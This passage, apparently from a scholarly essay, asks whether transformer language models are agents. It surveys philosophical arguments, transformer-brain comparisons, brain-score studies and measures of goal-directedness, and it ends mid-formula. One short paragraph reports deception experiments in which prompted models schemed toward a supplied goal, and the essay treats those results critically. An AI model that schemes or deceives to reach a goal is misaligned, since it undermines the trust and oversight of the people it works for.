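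Arguments from embodiment bear more directly on agency. Barandiaran and Almendros note that a model analysing a photograph doesn't move around, look again and find out what its movements changed. This is a fair description of a chatbot, but some AI systems control bodies. Goldstein and Levinstein mention PaLM-E, a Google system that joined a language model to a robotic arm and could pick out a bag of potato chips when asked. They also think that a person who lived entirely through text could have beliefs and desires. A coding agent can find out what its actions changed without a body, since it edits a file, runs the program and reads what happened. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that nothing in the agent's surroundings is good or bad for the agent, but that objection is again about normativity, and giving the system a body wouldn't answer it.

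### Agency as a social status

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that these debates look for agency in the wrong place. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that it belongs to relations between people and can't be found inside an individual system:

1. Something is an agent when others treat it as accountable: they praise or blame it, recognise its right to act and expect it to meet obligations.
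2. People don't consistently treat AI systems this way.
3. Therefore present AI systems are not agents in this sense.

One of their tests is whether you would give an AI agent a gift and expect it to return the favour. They also point to languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can show who a speaker thinks is acting, which lets anthropologists observe how people assign agency. They worry about "agency washing", in which a company avoids blame by presenting its product as the actor. They would prefer something like a licence, which a society can grant for a limited purpose and take back, as California has done with driverless cars.

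This is a useful account of a social status, but it doesn't help predict what a system will do. Two users can disagree about whether a system is an agent without changing its next command. The account also gives no reason to think that transformers can't be agents. If courts and customers began to hold AI systems accountable, the systems would become agents in this sense without any change to their parameters. Timaite and Castelle accept that something like this could happen.

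In some experiments on deception, researchers tell a model in the prompt that it wants to achieve a certain outcome, then report that it schemed to achieve it. If the prompt supplied the goal, the result may show that the model can plan or deceive, but it isn't evidence that the model has goals of its own.

### What models represent

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models meet the requirements that established theories set for having beliefs and desires. They find strong evidence that models represent the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

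The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This alone wouldn't prove much, since the probe might be recovering the list of moves and computing the board from it. The researchers therefore altered the activity that seemed to encode a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Memorisation is also a poor explanation. Every game begins with one of four moves, and when the researchers left all the games starting with one of them out of the training data, the model still did equally well on those games.

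Other researchers found that Othello-GPT may compute its next move from the board using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this makes its behaviour look less like reasoning. Othello-GPT also falls far short of having desires. Its training rewarded it for predicting the next move, not for winning, so a model can represent a game in detail without wanting any particular result.

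In a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers found something closer to planning. They traced the calculations behind the model's rhyming poems and saw that features for possible rhyme words became active before the model wrote the line leading up to them. A system that outputs one token at a time can therefore still choose early words to fit a later one.

Goldstein and Levinstein also hold that having beliefs and desires requires stable dispositions to act, and they think the evidence that language models have these is inconclusive. Coding agents are the strongest evidence for them, since they break a task into parts, test the results and change the plan when it fails. But users supply the goals, and each session has traditionally started without memory of earlier ones, although persistent memory has weakened this second objection.

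The most serious difficulty is instability, because a slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible answers. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, one with the goal of writing a poem and another with the goal of winning at chess. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The answer matters for goal independence, because a goal that lasts for one conversation and comes from its first message is probably the user's, while a goal that persisted across thousands of unrelated conversations would need another source. Goldstein and Levinstein propose testing how a model's strategies in games change as researchers vary the prompt.

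### Present designs and possible machines

Some of these objections apply only to present designs. Engineers can add memory, robotic bodies and schedules that start an agent without a new instruction, and they have already done much of this. Better training may also reduce instability.

Individuality and normativity would require a much bigger change, because a machine would have to depend on its own activity to continue existing. Barandiaran and Almendros don't rule this out, but they suggest that the absence of these properties may be a safety feature, since a system that creates its own norms is also "open to revolt". Seth objects to the idea that digital computers could be conscious, but thinks artificial consciousness would be more plausible in machines more like brains or living things. Keshet explicitly targets systems that learn by next-token prediction and generate text by sampling.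 However, the argument relies partly on the idea that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding them, which would apply to any computer program.

Popa's argument covers every machine that people design for a purpose, even artificial organisms that could reproduce, since a research project would explain why they existed. The objection concerns where a machine came from, so no improvement in architecture could meet it. But the example of the baker's daughter counters this argument more directly than the others. The transformer design therefore doesn't rule out goal independence, and finding out whether a particular model has any requires testing its behaviour and internal activity.

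## Do transformers work like brains?

People are the clearest example of agents, so a transformer that worked like a human brain would have a better claim to agency than one that only produced similar text. But most research comparing transformers with brains shows only that neurons could carry out something like attention, and there is much less evidence that they do. These two claims are easy to confuse, but a brain doesn't use every method it could. For example, a child could learn to multiply in binary, as a pocket calculator does, but children don't normally multiply that way.

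### Attention as memory retrieval

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that stores patterns and can restore a whole pattern from a damaged copy, much as a few notes can bring back a song. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a new version of this network. Here is its update rule beside the attention formula:

$$\xi^{\mathrm{new}}=X\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta X^{T}\xi)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

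The columns of *X* are the stored patterns, ξ is the cue, and β controls how strongly the best match dominates. As in attention, the output is a weighted average, here of the stored patterns.

Suppose the network stores (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, −2, −2), and the cue is (2, 2, 1, 0), a damaged copy of the first. The dot products are 10 and 6. If β is 1/√4, or one half, the scaled scores are 5 and 3, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is about (2, 2, 1.5, 1.5). A second update gives about (2, 2, 1.99, 1.99), which is almost the original pattern. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update, which is all a transformer layer performs, is usually enough when the stored patterns are very different from each other.

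The basic Hopfield rule matches the attention formula exactly only if β is 1/√*d* and the same vectors serve as keys and values, because the rule returns the same patterns that it compares with the cue. A transformer computes keys and values separately, so *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) limits the exact match to a single attention calculation without the learned steps that produce queries, keys and values. Ramsauer and colleagues add those steps to reach the full formula.

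This mathematical equivalence connects attention to an idealised model of memory, not to anything scientists have recorded in a brain. It also covers only attention, which is one part of a transformer layer.

### The hippocampus

Researchers have taken the comparison furthest with the hippocampus, a small region deep in the brain that is essential for navigation and for remembering events. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) describes a modified transformer trained to predict what it would meet next while moving around a map. If it starts at a cat and goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west, it should meet the cat again. It can predict this in an unfamiliar place only if it has learned how space works.

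A standard transformer labels each token with its place in the sequence. Whittington and colleagues instead had the model learn its own position codes and update them with each move. Queries and keys used only these codes, and values used only the objects, so attention retrieved what had previously appeared at that location. After training, some position codes were active at regularly spaced points across the map. They resembled grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire in a hexagonal pattern as an animal walks.

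Very different systems can produce similar patterns, so resemblance alone is weak evidence. Whittington and colleagues also compared the equations of their transformer with those of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, an existing model of the hippocampus. Both models weight past observations by dot products, though the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine doesn't use softmax and has some extra weightings that they expect to become constant with learning. The two models are therefore closely related mathematically, and neuroscientists had built the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine to explain recordings from animals. This is better evidence than the Hopfield equivalence, but it is still indirect. It also has little bearing on language, since people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech.

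The most direct biological evidence concerns the separation of keys from values. In *Key-value memory in the brain*, Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025) propose that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, stores values. They compare the keys to a book's index, which helps you find a page but doesn't contain its text.

In one experiment that Gershman and colleagues review, rats learned to expect a shock in a particular place. A day later they froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different place. Briefly returning them to the original place restored the distinction, unless they had hippocampal damage. Gershman and colleagues think the reminder serves as a cue for finding the right key, which the damaged hippocampus can't supply. Similarly, people can tell that they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as if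 the brain matched the query to a key before retrieving the value.

These findings support the idea that the brain's memory has separate addresses and contents. They don't show that the brain computes softmax or learns its keys as a transformer does. An older theory, in which the hippocampus indexes memories stored in the neocortex, also fits the findings well.

### Building attention out of cells

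Softmax is hard for neurons to compute because it requires a total over all the tokens, and a single synapse (the connection between two neurons) has no obvious access to that total.

In *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023) suggest that astrocytes supply the total by which a transformer's attention calculation divides. A single human astrocyte can cover up to two million synapses, and astrocytes can strengthen or weaken the synapses they surround. Biologists long regarded them as support cells.

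Kozachkov and colleagues' simulated network alternates between two phases. In the writing phase, it takes in tokens one at a time. Synapses between neurons change to store each token, while the neurons' connections to the astrocyte build up a running sum. In the reading phase, one token serves as the query, and the astrocyte uses the sum to set how much to scale down the synapses. The output approximates attention more closely as the network gets more neurons. They tested this with parameters from ALBERT, a small language model, using the first 200 words of their own abstract as input. With enough neurons, the simulated astrocyte's activity closely followed ALBERT's softmax totals.

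A brain could compute something like attention if its cells behave as Kozachkov and colleagues' model assumes. To keep up with speech, the connections between neurons and astrocytes would probably have to change in under a second, and nobody had observed this by 2023. Kozachkov and colleagues also describe a circuit that performs the same computation without astrocytes, though its biology is doubtful too. To test their hypothesis, they propose training an animal and a transformer on the same memory task, then silencing the astrocytes in the animal's hippocampus. If the activity there still resembled the transformer's as much as before, the astrocytes were probably not performing the computation. Researchers can't yet silence astrocytes precisely enough to try this.

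*The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) extends the comparison to the neocortex. König and Negrello treat each small column of cortex as a transformer layer, with signals from higher areas as queries, signals from neighbouring columns as keys, and sensory input as values. They call this mapping speculative and offer it as a source of predictions to test.

Others see hardly any likeness. According to *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), only the transformer's simplified neurons and the connections between them have a strong analogy in the brain. Transformers lack electrical spikes and a variety of synapses, for example. This is a fair description of the hardware, but Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, find parallels in the algorithm. They accept that the circuits differ, but note that both the neocortex and the transformer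 learn by predicting and select information according to context.

None of these similarities involves goals. A system could retrieve memories exactly as a person does and still pursue only what its user asked for.

### Feedback

A transformer sends information through its layers once, from first to last, to produce each token, whereas the cortex is full of loops. König and Negrello note that sensory input can account for as little as 10 to 15% of the synapses on the neurons that receive it, and that activity from elsewhere in the cortex dominates the computation.

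A language model's main loop feeds each new token back in as part of the next input. Written reasoning makes much more use of this loop. A model can write down a tentative answer, then check and correct it over thousands of passes, which in practice greatly narrows the difference from brains. The loop carries little information at each step, though. A layer can look up what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens, but the results of the top layers return to the bottom only as the token that the software picked.

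*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) contrasts conventional transformers, which send every token through the same layers in the same order, with the cortex, where only the relevant columns are active at any time. Newer language models often use a "mixture of experts", which switches between specialised modules and is a little more like the cortex. Ohmae and Ohmae add that recurrent transformers now perform about as well as ordinary ones, so the single pass is probably not a fundamental difference from the brain.

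### Working memory

A person can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once, and usually remembers the gist of a long conversation but forgets most of the wording. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model with a context window of a million tokens, or roughly 770,000 words. Attention can give a model direct access to any token in its window. Kozachkov and colleagues call the transformer's need to store all the tokens a "major roadblock" to accepting it as a model of how brains process language.

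External memory makes transformers and brains more alike, since agents can summarise long histories and keep notes, as people with limited memories do. It also weakens a common objection, made in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that language models have no episodic memory, meaning no record of what happened to them and when. This is true of a model on its own, but an agent with a dated log of its actions has such a record.

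*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) says that language models lack *lived* episodic memory. An agent reads its own log as it would read someone else's. The log lets the agent operate more independently, but anyone who edits it also changes what the agent treats as its past.

### Text and the body

Children learn language while looking, touching, moving and talking to people who answer them. Many models now train on images and sound as well as text, which makes their input more like a child's, but the mechanism stays much the same. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains that a vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and processes them with the same kind of attention that transformers use for words.

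Multimodal training still doesn't let a model act on what it sees. *Epistemological Fault Lines* cites failures by multimodal models in tests of intuitive physics, although results like these go out of date quickly. Chai and Railton describe action as a primary way of learning, because its results can contradict what the agent expected. Coding agents can learn this way, but only from files and programs. A robot that learned from its own movements would learn more like a child does.

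### Learning from errors

In training, a procedure called backpropagation starts from the error in the model's output and works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each parameter contributed. A synapse doesn't seem to receive the result of any such calculation. In the best-known biological rule, Hebbian learning, a synapse gets stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together, which requires only information available at the synapse.

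Brains do learn from errors. In the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, a dedicated pathway carries error signals to particular neurons, weakening the synapses that were active just before. According to predictive coding, a leading theory of the neocortex, each level produces its own prediction errors and learns from them locally. Gershman and colleagues say that if the brain learns its keys and values as a transformer does, it needs some biologically plausible substitute for backpropagation. Written reasoning, external memory and multimodal training don't narrow this difference in learning, because none of them changes how developers adjust the parameters.

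Systems with different learning rules or training objectives can still develop similar abilities. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers trained a model to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. The error is to treat the training objective as a full description of what the system does.

Reinforcement learning may be the most important similarity for goal independence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) compares it to how the brain's dopamine system processes reward. If rewards can give animals lasting tendencies, they can plausibly do the same to a model. But an animal's rewards depend largely on its bodily needs, whereas developers choose a model's rewards.

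### How much language children hear

Models need far more language than children do. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, and at most 30 to 40 million by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a figure of about 100 million words by the age of 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million.

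Solar Open 2 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is around 9 trillion words, or about 90,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard. That much training data is not unusual for a current model. Llama 3, from 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

The ratio is only a rough guide, because a child who hears "cup" can usually see the cup and may be reaching for it. Kozachkov and colleagues suggest that training a large model is more like evolution than like one person's childhood. The comparison has some merit, since babies don't start from random connections. But babies aren't born knowing any words, so evolution can't account for the whole gap.

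Researchers also train small models on more childlike amounts of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the latest round of a competition that limits training text to 100 million or 10 million words. Even these models don't learn quite as children do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) points out that most of them go through their data several times, and a model that makes ten passes over 100 million words reads a billion words in training.

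*Baby Scale* (2026) used a more realistic source, transcripts of videos that recorded what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months of age. With more of this data, models improved acceptably on grammar but less on meaning and knowledge of the world. This is roughly what one would expect if children get much of their knowledge of the world from sources other than speech.

Children also get better at learning. *Children, but not language models* found that children's vocabulary grows faster and faster relative to the number of words they hear. The models' vocabulary did not, even when they were trained on speech addressed to children. Children therefore probably need less language than models because of how they learn as well as what they hear. Multimodal training may supply some of the context that text lacks, but models trained this way still need far more words than a child hears.

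### Learning after training

Practice changes a person's brain, so someone who learns to ride a bicycle on Monday can still ride it on Tuesday. A language model's parameters, by contrast, normally stay fixed while people use it.

A trained model can pick up a new task from its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given three sentences in an invented code and their translations may be able to translate a fourth. Ohmae and Ohmae explain that attention carries information from the prompt through the network and changes how the network responds, almost as if training had adjusted its parameters. The model needs far fewer examples than it did in training, but it loses the new skill when the conversation ends.

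Saved notes narrow the gap further by carrying information into later sessions. They work well for facts and instructions, but less well for skills that take practice. Van Duijn and colleagues mention that a harness can also use reinforcement learning to adapt an agent based on the results of its actions. This is closer to how people learn, but it means the agent's behaviour can change after testing.

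Fixed parameters affect goal independence in two ways. If training has left a model with an unintended goal, every copy of the model starts every session with it. But a model with fixed parameters can't acquire a lasting new goal through use unless something outside the parameters, such as its notes, preserves it. Fixed parameters make self-governance harder still. An agent that judged its own conduct to be wrong could save a rule against repeating it, but it couldn't change the tendency in its parameters that produced the conduct.

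## What do matches between language models and human brains or behaviour show?

Transformers and brains could have similar internal activity even if their mechanisms differ. Researchers usually test this with a brain score, which measures how well a model's activity predicts recorded brain activity. Early studies reported very high scores. Later work suggests that some of the match is real, but much of it has more ordinary explanations.

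### How researchers compute a brain score

Researchers first record people's brain activity while they read or listen. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Electrocorticography uses electrodes placed directly on the brain, usually in epilepsy patients, and tracks much faster changes. The researchers then give the same text to a language model and save the activity of one of its layers, which for the 2019 model GPT-2 XL is a list of 1,600 numbers per token.

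Next they fit a linear map, which predicts each voxel's activity as a weighted sum of those numbers:

$$\hat{y}=w_1a_1+w_2a_2+\dots+w_na_n$$

Here the *a*'s are the model's numbers, the *w*'s are the weights, and *ŷ* is the predicted brain activity. Ridge regression chooses weights that fit one part of the recordings well but penalises large weights, because a map with 1,600 adjustable weights could otherwise fit the noise. The researchers then use the map to predict brain activity for text they held back, and calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real recordings.

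Even a perfect model's predictions would have a correlation below 1 with brain recordings, because the recordings are noisy. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate the highest achievable correlation, called the noise ceiling, from how well other people's brain activity predicts one person's. They then divide the model's raw correlation by this ceiling to get its brain score. For example, a raw correlation of 0.2 with a ceiling of 0.4 gives a brain score of 0.5. A model with a brain score of 1 would have reached the ceiling but would still not predict everything in the recording.

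### The case that brains predict words

The most influential study is *The neural architecture of language* (2021), in which Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. Ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, five read 52 sentences while electrodes recorded their brain activity, and five listened to eight stories in a scanner. GPT-2 XL matched the recordings best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variation in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the recordings better. Transformers did surprisingly well even before training, when their parameters were random. Schrimpf and colleagues took these results as evidence that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer design may itself make a model more brain-like.

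Two other studies looked for signs that the brain predicts upcoming words. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), the neuroscientist Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from electrodes in nine patients listening to a 30-minute podcast, and found that activity before a word began contained information about that word. In *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain listening to speech* (2023), Caucheteux and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They could predict brain activity slightly better when they added a language model's representations of upcoming words to its representations of the words already heard.

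### Does the brain translate English into German?

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, accept that language models predict brain activity well but doubt that this is because brains and models both predict upcoming words. They recorded the brain activity of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories, and computed brain scores for 97 sets of representations from language models, translation systems and other language software.

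Like Schrimpf, they found that representations useful for predicting the next word had high brain scores, with a correlation of 0.85. But brain scores correlated just as well (0.86) with how well a representation predicted the other 96. Brain scores also had a correlation of 0.78 with how well a representation predicted the internal activity of an English-to-German translation system. By Schrimpf's reasoning, this would suggest that the brain understands English by translating it into German, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German. A better explanation is that brains and language software both need many kinds of information about language, so representations that contain a lot of it do well on all these measures.

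Antonello and Huth also compared layers within GPT-2 Small. Its twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, so if the brain encodes such predictions, this layer should explain some brain activity that earlier layers can't. But it explained no activity anywhere in the cortex that the ninth layer didn't. The brain could still be predicting ideas instead of words, which Antonello and Huth find plausible but too vague to test.

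They respond similarly to the studies by Goldstein and Caucheteux. Anyone who hears "better late than" and recognises the proverb has information about the word "never". That information could be a by-product of understanding the first three words, even if the brain isn't trying to predict the fourth. So the brain may well predict upcoming words, but high brain scores don't show that it does.

### A leak between training and test data

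In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues found a more basic fault in several studies, including Schrimpf's. These studies had shuffled their data before dividing it, so some neighbouring sentences from the same passage were split between the training and test sets.

Suppose a reader is alert during a passage about bees and drowsy during one about volcanoes. A voxel's activity is 5.1, 5.3, 5.2 and 5.4 over the four sentences about bees, and stays close to 2 over the four about volcanoes. If only the third sentence about bees is in the test set, a program can average its neighbours, 5.3 and 5.4, and predict 5.35. The true value is 5.2, so the prediction is very good even though the program has no information about bees or language. If all four sentences about bees are in the test set, the program has no neighbours to average and loses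 this advantage.

Feghhi and colleagues built a baseline model on this principle. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, found that with shuffled data the baseline did about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, on all three of Schrimpf's datasets. It also accounted for over 80% of what GPT-2 XL predicted in the passage data, over half in the electrode data and nearly everything in the story data. When they kept neighbouring data together, the baseline's score fell to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

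This change removed most of Schrimpf's main results. Among models that take context into account, those better at predicting the next word no longer had reliably higher brain scores. The remaining scores were also small in absolute terms. Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL explained only about 3% of the variation in an average voxel in the passage data, before any correction for noise.

Much of that remainder had simple explanations too. In the electrode data, a word's position in its sentence predicted brain activity 91% as well as GPT-2 XL did. In the passage data, Hadidi and colleagues could account for over 85% of GPT-2 XL's predictions with position, the rate at which words appeared, and a list of numbers for each word that stayed the same regardless of context. But position may partly be a proxy for comprehension, because activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a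 sentence as people build up its meaning.

The same features explain almost everything that untrained transformers predict in these datasets. An untrained model still labels each token with its position, and summing its activity over a sentence also reveals the sentence's length. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute more of the match to the architecture. In their tests, untrained models scored about half as high as trained ones even when whole topics were held out, and the best results came from combining attention with position labels. Because position labels contributed to those results, they don't rule out Hadidi and colleagues' simpler explanation.

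### What survives the criticism

In *Open reviews* (2025), one of Goldstein's co-authors accepted the fault but warned against rejecting sound findings along with the flawed ones. Goldstein's and Caucheteux's studies had kept neighbouring data together, so the leak didn't affect them. Larger studies had also found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores, including one with fMRI recordings from 100 people. Hadidi and colleagues agree that their results apply only to Schrimpf's three datasets. They checked 28 studies that used other data, and only one had shuffled it.

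Other evidence suggests that the match isn't just an artefact. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the match held under new measures of similarity and appeared only with models trained on human language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a better test, in which researchers used a GPT-based model to choose sentences that should excite or suppress the brain's language regions. The sentences had the predicted effects in new participants. This is hard to explain by a leak, though the effect depended mainly on how surprising and how well-formed the sentences were.

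Researchers can also test what a match shows by altering the model. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting text well. These models did substantially worse than otherwise similar models on a set of more than 200 language tasks, so whatever makes a model match the brain seems to be useful for language. But Antonello and Huth would also expect this result, because training away the match could remove information that is useful for many tasks.

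These matches don't show that models and brains process language in the same way. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that we currently lack a criterion for telling a real match of mechanisms from a superficial correlation. That seems right for brain scores alone, because two systems can contain the same information and use it differently.

### Language and thought

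Most of these studies focus on the language network, a set of regions mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds strongly to sentences but hardly at all to arithmetic or music. People with damage confined to this network can lose much of their language but still do mathematics, reason and work out what others are thinking.

Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues applied this division to AI in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, such as the fact that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are". Functional competence is understanding and using language in the world, such as realising that keys locked inside the cabinet can't be used to open it. They judged that models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional competence, which often required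 special training or outside software.

AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight small language models with five sets of brain recordings, testing the models at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. The models' match to the recordings rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens and then levelled off. Their scores on grammar also levelled off early, while their scores on reasoning and knowledge of the world continued to rise. Larger models weren't reliably more brain-like.

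Early in training, the words that the models predicted badly tended to be the ones that slowed down 180 human readers. This link weakened as the models became better than people at guessing the next word. A model can therefore become more capable without becoming more like the human language network. Planning and reasoning, which an agent needs, seem to be among the abilities that develop later in training, without increasing that resemblance.

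Mahowald and colleagues' low opinion of language models' functional competence is now out of date. Millière and Buckner note that leading models match or exceed people on various tests of advanced mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, although a superficial change to a task can still make their performance collapse. Mahowald and colleagues also suggested that humanlike language use might require separate mechanisms for formal competence, and researchers have since looked for these mechanisms inside models.

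*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues) found units in 18 models that respond selectively to language. Disabling them reduced performance on language tests far more than disabling random units did. The most detailed comparison so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), studied 46 tasks in six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

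For each task, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical problems, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each artificial neuron by how much its activity changed between the two problems, multiplied by how sensitive the answer was to that activity. They then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each task. Tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Disrupting the top neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 points on tasks of different kinds.

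GPT-2, which couldn't do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the rest but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the result just reflects differences in the tasks' vocabulary. Han and colleagues say they had to infer which human brain network many of the tasks would use, because nobody has tested those tasks in a brain scanner.

This similarity is more interesting than a brain score because it concerns how a system divides up its work. It also extends beyond the language network. But all four categories are abilities rather than motives.

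Language models have also revived the question of how much language contributes to human thought. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) points out that models learn skills from language, such as inferring what a speaker means, that some researchers had thought people need before they can learn a language. Language may therefore contribute more to human thought than the brain scans suggest. *Language and Thought* (2025) is more cautious, concluding only that this is possible, because models learn from far more text than people do and have less built-in structure.

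### Centaur and human choices

Researchers can also compare models with human behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues further trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. A transcript might describe two slot machines and list a participant's choices and winnings so far, and the model would have to predict which machine the participant chose next.

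The result, called Centaur, predicted the choices of people whose data were left out of its training better than established psychological models did. It also made good predictions when the cover story or task was changed, and in some entirely new kinds of experiment. Binz and colleagues trained it only on behaviour, but its internal activity also became better at predicting brain activity.

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur can match people's choices without working as people do. When they tested its short-term memory, it recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people recall about seven. Another critique, *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), replaced the task description with an instruction to always give one particular answer. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, which suggests that it relied more on statistical patterns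 in the transcripts than on the instructions.

The model that best fits human behaviour may be the wrong one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* tested this with 20 vision models fitted to 4.5 million human judgments about which of several objects was the odd one out. The researchers had each model generate artificial answers, then checked whether the usual fitting method could identify which model had produced them. The best-fitting model wasn't always the one that had produced the answers, even though that model was among the candidates. When the answers come from people, the candidates may not include a correct model.

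Even if Centaur predicted people's behaviour perfectly, it wouldn't need goals like theirs. A poker player can predict that an opponent will bluff without wanting to bluff. If engineers connected Centaur to real slot machines, it might behave as if it wanted the winnings, and Dennett's intentional stance would then be a useful way to predict it. But the apparent goal would come from the people in the transcripts and from the researchers who chose to train Centaur to imitate them, so its behaviour wouldn't be evidence of goal independence.

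### From resemblance to agency

Brain scores are weak evidence that language models have agency. Human agency depends on brain activity, and language models have similar activity, but the studies don't measure the kind of activity that matters for agency. Antonello and Huth's participants only listened to stories, and recordings of people doing that can't show much about how people choose or pursue goals.

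The language network is also a poor place to look for agency. Someone who loses most of their language after a stroke can still want lunch, plan how to get it and be annoyed if the plan fails. If human agency can survive serious damage to the language network, a model that matched this network perfectly could still lack whatever makes people agents.

Vision is an even clearer example. Researchers found that artificial networks could predict activity in the brain's visual areas before they obtained similar results for language. But a network that only labels photographs isn't trying to bring anything about, and predicting brain activity well doesn't establish that it sees as people do. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) found that vision models that seemed to match one brain region equally well could differ sharply once the comparison included how that region relates to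 others.

Agency doesn't require much resemblance to humans either. AlphaZero plays chess and Go, and it examines tens of thousands of chess positions a second, which no human player does. It still counts as an agent on Butlin's account because it learned which moves lead to winning, and we can establish that without comparing its activity with a grandmaster's brain.

Brain data could provide better evidence if researchers recorded people pursuing a goal, focused on the regions that weigh rewards and select actions, and found matching activity in an AI agent as it worked. They would then need to alter that activity in the agent and check whether the agent began to pursue something else. If it did, that would be good evidence of goal-directedness. It wouldn't establish goal independence, let alone self-governance, because the activity might look the same wherever the goal came from.

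## Can a system's goal-directedness be measured?

Goal-directedness is the degree to which behaviour is organised around reaching an outcome. Success at a task is a poor measure of it because success also depends on ability. A beginner who loses a chess game to a champion may have tried hard to win, while a champion who loses to a six-year-old probably didn't try. Someone who saw only the results couldn't tell whether either player had tried.

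### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. They consider a system goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a certain goal helps predict its behaviour. In their main example, cheese is equally likely to be to a mouse's left or right, and the mouse moves left or right. They measure in four steps how far the mouse is directed towards the cheese.

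1. Assign a value to each outcome, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For every success rate the mouse could have, make a prediction that assumes this success rate and nothing else. For a rate of 90%, the prediction is a 90% chance of moving towards the cheese whichever side it is on, since there is no reason to assume that the mouse does better on the left.
3. Pick the prediction that best fits what the mouse does.
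4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every move as random.

The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and each prediction in step 2 is as random as its success rate allows. Because the predictions cover every success rate, a mouse that often fails to reach the cheese can still count as seeking it.

For a single decision, these predictions use the same softmax function as attention:

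$$p_\beta(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

Here *U(a)* is the expected value of option *a*, the sum runs over all the options, and β sets how reliably the predicted mouse takes the better one. If β is 0, it chooses at random. If β is very large, it always gets the cheese, and if β is negative, it tends to avoid it. With *n* options, the measure is

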